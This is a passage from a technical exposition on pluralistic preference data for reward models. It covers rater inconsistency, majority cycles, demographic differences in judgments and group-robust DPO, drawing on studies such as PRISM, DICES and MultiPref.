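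A 70% share for $A$ can arise when all members lean toward $A$, or when the group is split into two camps with firm, opposing preferences. It can also arise when 40% of members prefer $A$ and the other 60% have no preference and choose at random, which adds 30 points to each side. Nobody in that group prefers $B$, even though $B$ gets 30% of the choices.

In general, the fraction $\alpha$ of hidden non-preferences can be anything up to $1-|2p-1|$, and the variance of the $p_i$ can be anything from 0 to

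$$\tfrac14\big[1-\alpha-(2p-1)^2\big],$$

with the same labels in every case. More labels of the same kind don't help. If two groups with the same share need different treatment, any test that uses only these labels will be wrong about at least one of them half the time or more. The fair coin is also a generous assumption. If undecided raters tend to click the first answer, even the share is misleading.

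### Asking the same person again

Asking each person to label the same pair a second time helps distinguish a group split into two firm camps from one that is indifferent. Ten nurses in two firm camps would all repeat their first choices. If the ten were indifferent and chose at random, about five would repeat theirs, and the chance that all ten would is 1 in 1,024.

The general rule comes from splitting the variance of a single choice, counted as 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$:

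$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between members}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{within a person}}.$$

In a large group, labels from two different members differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Two labels from the same member differ, on average, with probability $2\,\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$. The first probability minus the second is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$, which measures only stable disagreement. When $p$ is 50%, this difference is 0 if everyone is indifferent and 50 percentage points if the group consists of two firm camps.

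Psychologists make the same comparison with correlations. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* compared people's ratings of faces with their own earlier ratings and with other people's. For gender, the correlations were 0.87 with their own ratings and 0.79 with other people's, so people largely shared a standard. For how dominant a face looks, they were 0.62 and 0.37, which suggests a good deal of stable personal taste.

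The method works only if the second answer is a fresh judgment. If raters remember their first choice and repeat it, an indifferent group looks like two camps with firm preferences. A longer wait reduces that risk but gives people time to change their minds, which can happen even within one session. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people chose between snacks and saw some pairs twice, and they were less likely to repeat a choice the further apart the two showings were.

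Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, describes a way to separate errors from changes in preference. He presents each pair twice within a session, with other questions in between, and again in later sessions. He assumes that a person's true preference stays fixed within a session and that each response is wrong with probability $e$. The two responses in a session then differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a reversal rate of 18% means an error rate of 10%. Any reversals between sessions beyond the within-session rate reflect changed preferences. If preferences drift within a session, as they did with the snacks, this method counts some of the drift as error.

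A single retest after a few days can't make these distinctions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged pairs of language-model answers after three days and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". Individual ambiguity would produce such a difference, whereas wrong clicks should affect strong and weak preferences alike. With so few comparisons, the difference could also be chance.

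Careless raters and unsure raters both change their answers to the same question, so we need other evidence to tell them apart, such as pairs with an obvious answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, where one person rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

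They attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference and 14 to preferences that people had constructed on the spot. For example, the same person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, and could see it as either balanced or evasive. Another four cases looked like task errors, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. These counts are rough because the classification depends on judging whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about.

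Inattention doesn't seem to explain all of the inconsistency. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, it persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear cases. Removing inconsistent raters also changes the results. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who removes them as noise may therefore make the group look stricter than it is.

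Retests also miss differences in how people understand the question. If some nurses take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean emotionally supportive, each can answer consistently, and the group looks divided between two stable preferences. Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement, but they would not remove one between nurses who understand the criteria the same way and weigh them differently. To distinguish the two cases, the developer has to ask raters how they understood the question.

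Hidden ties need a separate remedy, a "no preference" button. Saravanan and colleagues simulated pairs of responses that had matching preference shares but called for different actions: averaging out noise, personalizing, or asking the user. One label per person identified the right action little better than chance. Repeated labels identified the pairs that needed personalizing, and the button identified those with many hidden ties, but only the two together reliably distinguished all three cases. The researchers generated the data from their own model, so the simulation tests the mathematics, not how real raters behave.

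### Majorities that run in a circle

Everyone in a group can have a clear and stable ranking and the group still has none. Three members are enough:

| Member's ranking | $A$ or $B$ | $B$ or $C$ | $C$ or $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A, B, C$ | $A$ | $B$ | $A$ |
| $B, C, A$ | $B$ | $B$ | $C$ |
| $C, A, B$ | $A$ | $C$ | $C$ |
| Majority | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |

This is the Condorcet paradox. Each answer beats the next by two to one, and no three numbers can satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for each pair, although the true share is 67%.

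The fit is worse if some pairs are missing. Suppose the data contain only $A$ against $B$ and $B$ against $C$. Each gap is then $\log 2 = 0.69$, so $A$ ends up 1.39 points above $C$. This implies that 80% of members prefer $A$ to $C$, when in fact two thirds prefer $C$. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same paradox to show that a fitted reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

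Replacing Bradley-Terry with another formula wouldn't help. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair of answers is tied, scores can match every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities put the answers in a single order, and any scores that decrease along that order match the majorities. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three answers, so checking every set of three is enough to tell whether a cycle exists.

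It is less clear how common such cycles are. When Liu, Long and colleagues drew random mixes of the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the mixes were cyclic. They also proved that, with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that each rater draws a ranking at random, either with all rankings equally likely or from the Luce model, in which answers with larger weights $\lambda$ tend to rank higher.

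But in the Luce model, a random rater places answer $i$ above answer $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The whole population therefore has no cycle, and the cycles in the theorem come from the panel's limited size. The theorem is a good reason to distrust majorities from a few raters, but weak evidence that large groups have cyclic preferences. A cycle also does less harm if some answer outside it beats all the others. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53% of the vote, so a policy can give the fourth.

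Pair shares don't show whether the members' own choices are circular or only the group's combined choices are. In one of Birnbaum's examples, three consistent rankings each occur about a third of the time, as in the table. In another, every set of three choices is circular, with 66% running in one direction and 34% in the other. The pair shares in the two examples match to within one percentage point. Both examples concern one person who chooses repeatedly, but the arithmetic is the same for a hundred members who each choose once per pair. To tell the cases apart, we need all three choices from the same person, preferably more than once, because someone who chooses by coin toss will produce a circle a quarter of the time.

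Pair shares can also fail to show which answer would be a compromise. Suppose half of a group rank the answers $A, B, C$ and the other half $C, B, A$. Every pair splits evenly, and $B$ is everyone's second choice. If the rankings are $A, C, B$ and $B, C, A$ instead, every pair still splits evenly, but $C$ is everyone's second choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, note that infinitely many mixtures of raters can produce the same shares. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying the types of rater behind such data requires rankings of three or more answers.

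### How much a group label explains

The variance split also works for group labels. Write $p_g$ for the share in group $g$ and $p$ for the share across all groups:

$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_g)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_g(1-p_g)\big]}_{\text{within groups}}.$$

Suppose 60% of nurses and 40% of patients choose $A$, and the two groups are equally large. The overall share is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25. Each group's share differs from the overall share by 0.1, so the variance between groups is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Group membership therefore explains 4% of the variance. The other 96% is within the groups, and having each person label the same comparison more than once can separate it into stable disagreement and individual wavering.

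| Shares in two equal groups | Variance the label explains | Correct guesses using the label |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 55% |
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 60% |
| 70% and 30% | 16% | 70% |
| 90% and 10% | 64% | 90% |

The variance figure can make a label look less useful than it is. In the 60-40 case, guessing each person's choice from the label is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% without it. Still, four guesses in ten are wrong, even though the groups favour opposite answers. Health researchers split variance this way to judge how well social categories distinguish individuals. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* treats this as a separate goal from comparing the groups' averages.

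### Finer groups and thinner data

Dividing nurses into smaller groups reduces disagreement within groups only if the new label predicts their choices. Suppose half of the nurses work in emergency departments, where 75% choose $A$, and half on wards, where 45% do. Modeling them separately reduces the average variance within groups from 0.24 to about 0.22. If we divide them by month of birth instead, every subgroup presumably still splits 60 to 40, and the variance stays at 0.24. Adding more categories may not help. In *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, the number of groups formed by combining characteristics appeared unrelated to the variance between them.

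Finer labels also leave less data for each group. With 400 nurses and a share of 60%, the standard error of the share is 2.4 percentage points. Dividing the nurses into 16 groups of 25 raises it to 9.8 points for each group. Even if we assign the nurses at random, chance differences between the groups will appear to explain nearly 4% of the variance, as much as the real difference between nurses and patients did. A developer therefore has to test a finer label on people whose choices didn't go into the estimates.

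The numbers also give a rule of thumb. For a subgroup of 25, the subgroup's own data beat the estimate for all nurses only if its true share differs from theirs by more than about 10 points. A developer can also combine the two estimates, giving the subgroup's own data the weight

$$w = \frac{V}{V + p(1-p)/n},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true shares across subgroups and $n$ is the number of people in this one. If true shares typically differ from the average by 10 points, then $V = 0.01$ and $w$ is about one half. A subgroup of 25 in which 80% chose $A$ gets an estimate of about 70%.

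*Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain* describes such estimates as a way to include small groups in an analysis. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend such pooling for sparse groups, provided that researchers state its assumptions. The main assumption is that the subgroup resembles the rest, so the estimates are most misleading for small subgroups that really are unusual.

Some disagreement will remain within groups however raters are divided by recorded traits. Halpern and colleagues point out that raters who match on all of these traits can still disagree sharply. Grouping by such traits wouldn't isolate the raters who waver either, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent raters were. Even if a group had only one person, that person's own uncertainty would remain.

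### When a summary is enough

A defender of group scores can reply that they aren't meant to describe each member. An average income is useful even if few people earn exactly that amount, and a group score may similarly summarize what nurses tend to choose. This reply is fair when the decision depends only on the share of nurses who choose each style. A hospital that wants to make the most popular of two styles the default for all its nurses doesn't need to know why some chose the other. With more than two styles, the majority preferences between pairs of styles must also be free of cycles, or there must at least be one style that beats each of the others.

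A summary also works when a group is nearly unanimous. If 95% choose $A$, at most 10% of the responses can be hidden ties, and the variance between members can't exceed 0.0475. A person who wavers isn't always a problem either. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks $A$ in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on that preference can be reasonable.

The defence fails when the right response depends on why the choices differ, especially near an even split. Giving all ten nurses the short answer does no harm if they are indifferent, but if they form two firm camps of five, one camp gets an answer it would reject. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting ordinary labels for most pairs and repeats for a smaller subset. Diagnosing every pair separately could be expensive. Under their simulation settings, the worst-case guarantee for a single pair would need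 about 9,000 people to label it twice, although the simulations used at most 64 repeats per pair.

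## How much groups differ and how much their members disagree

People from different groups judge language models' answers differently, and on some topics the difference is large. But on most tasks researchers have studied, two members of the same group disagree almost as often as two people from different groups. A group's average also predicts one member's judgment poorly. In the little data on people who were asked the same question twice, many changed their answer.

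### Gaps between groups

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and more than 1,500 people around the world. Participants scored the models' answers and filled in a survey about their background. For each pair of answers, the researchers checked whether each reward model favoured the one the participant had scored higher. They compared the groups with the highest and lowest rates of agreement with the reward model.

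| Groups compared by | Median gap across nine reward models | Smallest and largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.3 points | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Marital status | 3.1 points | 2.0 to 7.3 |
| Employment | 3.6 points | 1.3 to 5.3 |
| Age | 4.4 points | 1.0 to 5.4 |
| Education | 4.4 points | 2.5 to 6.0 |
| Location | 5.8 points | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 6.0 points | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| English proficiency | 7.4 points | 4.2 to 11.1 |
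| Religion | 10.1 points | 7.8 to 16.1 |

Religion shows the widest gaps, but the gap between the best and worst groups tends to grow with the number of groups, and small groups can end up at either extreme by chance. For one reward model, a gap of 10.1 points between religions was compatible with chance (p = 0.22), while for another, a gap of 8.1 points between locations had a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰. Differences by ethnicity were statistically significant for all nine models, but differences by gender were significant for only four. The test treats every pair of answers as a separate observation even though each participant supplied several, so the p-values are probably too low.

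A reward model can match one group's choices more often than another's even when most members of both groups prefer the same answer. Suppose 90% of nurses and 60% of patients prefer answer $A$. A model that favours $A$ matches 90% of the nurses' choices and 60% of the patients'. This 30-point gap arises entirely because patients disagree more with one another.

PRISM also contains more direct evidence that groups want different things. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they cared about qualities such as creativity, factuality and safety. Li and colleagues found the clearest differences by religion, location and ethnicity. For instance, Black and African participants tended to put more weight on creativity, diversity and personalization.

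Different reward models tend to match the opinions of the same groups most closely. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open models from 2023 to score the answer options of 493 American opinion-poll questions. Elle then turned the scores for each question into a probability distribution and compared it with the real answers of 60 groups. The models' rankings of the groups, from closest to furthest, correlated at 0.67 on average. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among party groups, but only 0.30 among ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizenship. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Newer models may rank the groups differently.

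A reward model's overall match with people depended more on the model than on the group. For all PRISM participants together, the match ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models, where 1 is perfect. Part of this range may come from converting scores into probabilities. A reward model that gives options very different scores produces a concentrated distribution, which fits a divided population badly even if the model ranks the options in the right order.

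Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. People in their fifties found the answers 40.6% less helpful than the youngest adults did.

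These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they presumably describe differences in odds. If half of the White participants rated an answer above some level, a 44% increase in the odds would put the figure for Black participants at 59%. If half of the women rated an answer above some level of toxicity, an 18% decrease would put the figure for men at 45%. These differences are real, but the ratings of the two groups in each comparison would still mostly overlap.

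Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO on one group's ratings at a time. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from both groups. Training on liberals' ratings raised emotional awareness 5.0 percentage points more than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on White participants' ratings raised it 4.7 points more than training on Black participants'. On toxicity, training on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than training on men's. In all three comparisons, the better result came from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly. Harsh raters may just flag more of the bad answers, so the gains are weak evidence that the groups disagree about what makes an answer good. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, so "better" also depends on one language model's standard.

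*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) examined political content, where one would expect politics to matter most. In the study, 34 American crowd workers judged whether 1,000 posts about the 2024 presidential election contained conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. Political ideology reached a Cramér's V of 0.27 on one label, and most other demographic effects were small.

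Cramér's V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for perfect association. For a yes-or-no label, its square is the share of the variance that the groups explain, so 0.27 means about 7%. Two equal groups would produce this value if 63.5% of one and 36.5% of the other applied the label. The value may still exaggerate the role of ideology. Each worker labelled about 88 posts, so in a pool of 34 workers, a few unusually strict or lenient people on one side can look like a difference between the sides.

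### Agreement inside groups

DICES, a dataset of safety judgments, can show how often two members of a group disagree about the same answer, which PRISM can't because its participants held their own conversations. In the smaller version of DICES, 123 US raters judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had deliberately tested a chatbot's limits. A conversation counts as unsafe for a rater if they found any of 16 kinds of problem in it.

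*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 104 raters whose work was reliable. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It calculated alpha among a group's members and a matching figure between members and outsiders, then divided the first by the second. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

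| Group | Raters | Agreement among members | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters to see which ratios could be due to chance. Age and gender alone made no significant difference. Race mattered somewhat, and race combined with gender mattered more. White raters as a whole seem to lack cohesion because the women didn't agree with each other, even though the men did. White men agreed so much because they called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. Their ratio, which is based on nine people, was the only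 one in the table that remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Asian women agreed less with one another than with outsiders. A reward model for Asian women would have to average judgments that agree barely more than they would by chance, and its score would describe few of them well. But alpha may make all the groups look more divided than they are. Raters called about twice as many conversations safe as unsafe, and alpha discounts agreement that this imbalance makes likely by chance. Other measures showed much higher agreement, so the differences between the two columns are more informative than the values.

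Region separated raters better when Prabhakaran and colleagues studied social-media posts that 4,309 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. The ratio of agreement within a region to agreement with everyone else was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, but close to 1 for the regions around China and India. Agreement within a region never exceeded 0.143. A group can differ clearly from other people even when its own members agree little. For example, raters over 50 from the Chinese cultural region had one of the highest ratios, 2.2, but their agreement was only 0.137 with each other and 0.061 with everyone else.

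Ali and colleagues' participants showed the same pattern on toxicity. Alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 among both men and women, so although men were more lenient on average, splitting the raters by gender didn't produce groups whose members agreed with each other. Of the answers shown to several people, 85.3% received different ratings. Three people picking points at random on a five-point scale would differ 96% of the time, so 85.3% is less disagreement than it sounds.

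How much people disagree depends heavily on the question. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, counted unanimous ratings in several content moderation datasets, which averaged between five and six raters per text. All raters chose the same point on the scale for 36% of texts when rating violence, 11% for acceptability, and 2% for hate speech. A group label therefore has little disagreement to explain in many of the violence ratings and a great deal in the hate speech ratings, but these percentages don't show whether people disagree along group lines.

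### From a group's average to one person

The ecological fallacy is inferring a person's behaviour from the average of their group. White raters may be more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, but a particular white rater may never do so. A reward model that takes a group as input has to make this inference every time it scores a response for an individual user.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether group information helps a model that can already learn about individuals. They used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments are toxic. Their baseline network had a separate output layer for each rater on top of a shared language model. They then added a layer for each group, such as one for women and one for men. As a control, they kept these added layers but assigned raters to the groups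 at random.

| Raters | No group layers | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

The numbers are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that here gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight. Real groups did no better than random ones, and the same was true for age, education and sexual orientation. This is a hard test of whether group information helps, because the network had already been trained on other judgments by the same people. Group information added nothing to those judgments, but it might still help predict the judgments of people who weren't in the training data.

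In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for raters who were not in the training data. They collected 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and safety from 2,614 people, and trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, to predict them. The model's input was either the text alone or the text with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the rater, or both. For raters who were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions, but the identification number improved them much more, and using both was hardly better than using the number alone. For new raters, adding demographics hardly improved on the text alone.

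The researchers suspected that the model was using demographics to recognize individual raters, so they separated raters with common profiles from raters whose profile nobody else shared. The gains were concentrated among raters with unique profiles. The model had used a combination such as "Hispanic, 40 to 44, a woman, a college degree" to identify one person. This makes some earlier successes look less impressive, including those of DEM-MoE on datasets where it had seen most of the test raters in training.

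Even if a profile can't predict a stranger's judgment, it might still help a model predict the spread of judgments in the stranger's group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* compares the predictions of 23 open models, with and without a profile, to real ratings by 971 people. Averaged over all groups, profiles barely changed how well the instruction-trained models matched the ratings, but they moved these models closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. The harm was greatest for offensiveness, and profiles that combined two attributes made it worse. Models without instruction training didn't show this difference between groups, so instruction training may be the cause.

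One example shows how a profile can erase disagreement within a group. Four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a crude comment about men who make laws about women's bodies. All the men chose the second or third of five points. Two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle, and one found it very offensive. The average rating is the same for both groups. When Llama 70B received a woman's profile, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", the women's most common answer, and almost none on the upper half of the scale, where one of the four women had placed the comment. The real spread is uncertain with only four people per group. This problem is general in these data, which have about six ratings per text from all groups together.

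### Why raters disagree about ordinary answers

Most of these studies concern toxic or offensive text, but reward models learn largely from choices between two answers to everyday requests. Zhang and colleagues used the individual labels from two datasets to study why raters disagree on such pairs. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the helpfulness of each answer separately, and the researchers derived about 12,000 preferences from the scores.

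A pair counted as diverging when raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone had at most a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. But serious conflicts, in which each answer had at least one strong supporter, were more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%). The measured rate of disagreement therefore depends a good deal on how a dataset asks for raters' opinions and how strong a disagreement must be to count.

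Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request that allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
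| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| A refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

These percentages are rough, because three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset (kappa was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the largest category is easy to recognize. In one pair, the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer is 356 words long while the other is 53.

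The causes of disagreement differ in how much a group label could help. A label wouldn't help with rater errors, because a rater who misses a mistake isn't expressing a community's values. When a request has two readings, the developer could train the model to ask the user which one they meant. In one such pair, the user tells the model to pretend to be a database server, and one answer describes the server while the other starts to act as one. The user's country or age wouldn't settle which answer they wanted.

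Group labels are more promising for disagreements about refusals, which involve judgments of harm that may vary between communities. For length, format and complexity, a label helps only if these tastes differ between groups. Zhang and colleagues classified the reasons for disagreement, not the raters, so their results don't show whether they do. The same person may also want 50 words about a necklace and 1,000 about a medical diagnosis, and a fixed group label can't capture that difference.

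### How often people disagree with themselves

Raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 judged each pair once, so some of the recorded disagreement may come from raters who would not answer the same way twice. Retests of preference pairs are rare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people rejudged their pairs after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. This rate would result if each person picked a favourite 80% of the time, independently at each showing, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The rate was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones, which would correspond to picking the favourite about 85% and 71% of the time, respectively.

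Two different people who prefer the same response and waver equally often would also agree only 68% of the time. Four such people would fail to be unanimous on 59% of pairs, even with identical tastes, compared with 39% in MultiPref. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because MultiPref leaves out mild splits and its raters may be more consistent. Still, much of the apparent disagreement between people could come from each person's own wavering. Finding a plausible cause of disagreement, such as answer length, doesn't rule this out, because one person can waver between a short answer and a long one.

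The 68% should be treated with caution. Participants could also call two answers "about the same", and a change from a preference to a tie counted as a failure to repeat, so outright reversals were probably rarer than 32%. With 75 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points, and having only ten participants adds further uncertainty. The pairs were also unusual because the researchers had chosen ones in which a chatbot's memory of the user made a substantial difference to the answer, and users may not have settled views about that. Because slight preferences were unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong ones, which left 291 pairs out of 821 usable judgments.

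Judgments are more consistent on other tasks. The screened contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other 73% of the time, which is more often than these ten people repeated their own judgments. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted the same news texts by topic twice, and the two rounds agreed with an alpha of about 0.80. That result comes from a single rater, on a task that has something close to a correct answer.

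Raters' wavering isn't always the main source of disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) split the variance in one set of labels and found that stable differences between raters mattered more than random noise. Some pairs of raters consistently interpreted the texts alike, while others consistently diverged. A figure for individual ambiguity from one task may therefore not hold for another.

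### Where a group label helps

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared the value of demographics across topics. They trained one language model to predict ratings from the text alone and another to predict them from the text and a description $R$ of the rater. The usable information in the description is the reduction in the average loss on new raters:

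$$I(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, R)\big],$$

where $x$ is the text and $y$ the rating. The description could be a list of demographic attributes or a set of the rater's earlier ratings. It could also be a value profile, a short text in which a language model summarizes the values that seem to lie behind those ratings, such as a high tolerance for offensive language.

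Earlier ratings were the most informative, and value profiles kept more than 70% of the information in those ratings in the four largest datasets. Demographics generally added little. The exception was OpinionQA, a collection of answers to American opinion polls, where political affiliation was highly predictive. Of the five datasets with demographic data, OpinionQA was also the only one where value profiles were no more informative than demographics. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may extract more information from a demographic profile.

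Sorensen and colleagues also grouped raters with similar value profiles, which gives some idea of why demographics help with one topic and fail with another. On the opinion polls, two clusters preserved 51% of the usable information about raters. When the researchers allowed more clusters, one consisted mostly of liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives, although the method had no access to raters' politics. On the larger version of DICES, where raters judge chatbot safety, two clusters preserved 60%. They separated people with a high tolerance for offensive language from people who reacted strongly to it. Four clusters cut almost evenly across the demographic groups, so age, gender and race were poor guides to which cluster a rater belonged to.

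Dividing raters into a few clusters worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments. *Who and What?* (2026), a separate analysis of how people label text, offers a possible reason. Individual raters' reactions to particular items accounted for much of the variation in labels, and for more of it than raters' characteristics or the items alone. For example, a rater may be strict about insults but relaxed about profanity, which a single scale from "sensitive" to "tolerant" would miss.

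Which group a model agrees with more can also change with the dataset. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared three language models from 2024 with human raters on four tasks. The models agreed more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, and more with non-white raters on one of the toxicity datasets. These differences were small, and the best predictor of agreement by far was how much the human raters disagreed about a text. That is partly arithmetic, because when raters disagree, any answer contradicts some of them. Lai and colleagues found the same demographic groups at a disadvantage across models of different sizes and families. However, they compared patterns of model uncertainty rather than whether labels matched, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

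A group label is most clearly useful when the content concerns whatever defines the group. Ideology predicts answers to political polls, and Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that LGBTQ raters tend to find homophobic content more toxic. They expect group labels to help more on such content than on their own data, which cover toxicity in general. Region also predicts, to some extent, what people find offensive. Age or gender alone is a weak predictor of how someone will judge the safety of a chatbot conversation. There is little evidence that preferences about the length and format of everyday answers vary by demographic group. Sorensen and colleagues' clusters of PRISM participants separate people who like simplicity from people who want nuanced and comprehensive answers, and a developer could learn that preference more easily by asking users about it than by asking their age.

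## What training does to a divided group

Suppose 60% of nurses prefer a short answer, $A$, and 40% prefer a detailed one, $B$. A model trained for nurses may not reflect this split. The training data may contain only the majority's choice, and policy training can turn a 60% share into near certainty. If the developer also gives extra weight to groups with a high loss, some of that weight can go to groups whose members disagree instead of groups that the model serves badly.

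### When the most popular answer becomes the label

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, extended DPO to protect groups that a model serves badly. They add the group to the prompt as text, so the policy can answer the same question differently for each group, whereas MaxMin-RLHF gives everyone the same policy. Write $x_g$ for the prompt with the group's text added. Each group has its own DPO loss, averaged over its own preference pairs:

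$$L_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(\beta h)\big], \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x_g)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x_g)}.$$

The quantity $h$ measures how far training has raised the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all pairs, so large groups dominate. Group-robust DPO minimizes the largest group loss instead:

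$$\min_\pi\, \max_g\, L_g(\pi).$$

The algorithm keeps a weight $\alpha_g$ for every group, and the weights add up to one. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a preference pair at random from all $N$ pairs. Say it belongs to group $g$, which has $N_g$ pairs, and has loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta N \ell / N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
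3. Update the policy on this pair, with the usual DPO step multiplied by $N\alpha_g/N_g$.

Groups that build up a high loss therefore gain weight. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups coming up less often. Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate the method to GRPO, which is also the abbreviation for group relative policy optimization, an unrelated algorithm.

They also prove that the ideal policy is the same with or without the worst-group rule. Each group has its own prompts, so a policy with no limits could serve every group perfectly at once. The weights matter only because a real model has limited data, capacity and training time.

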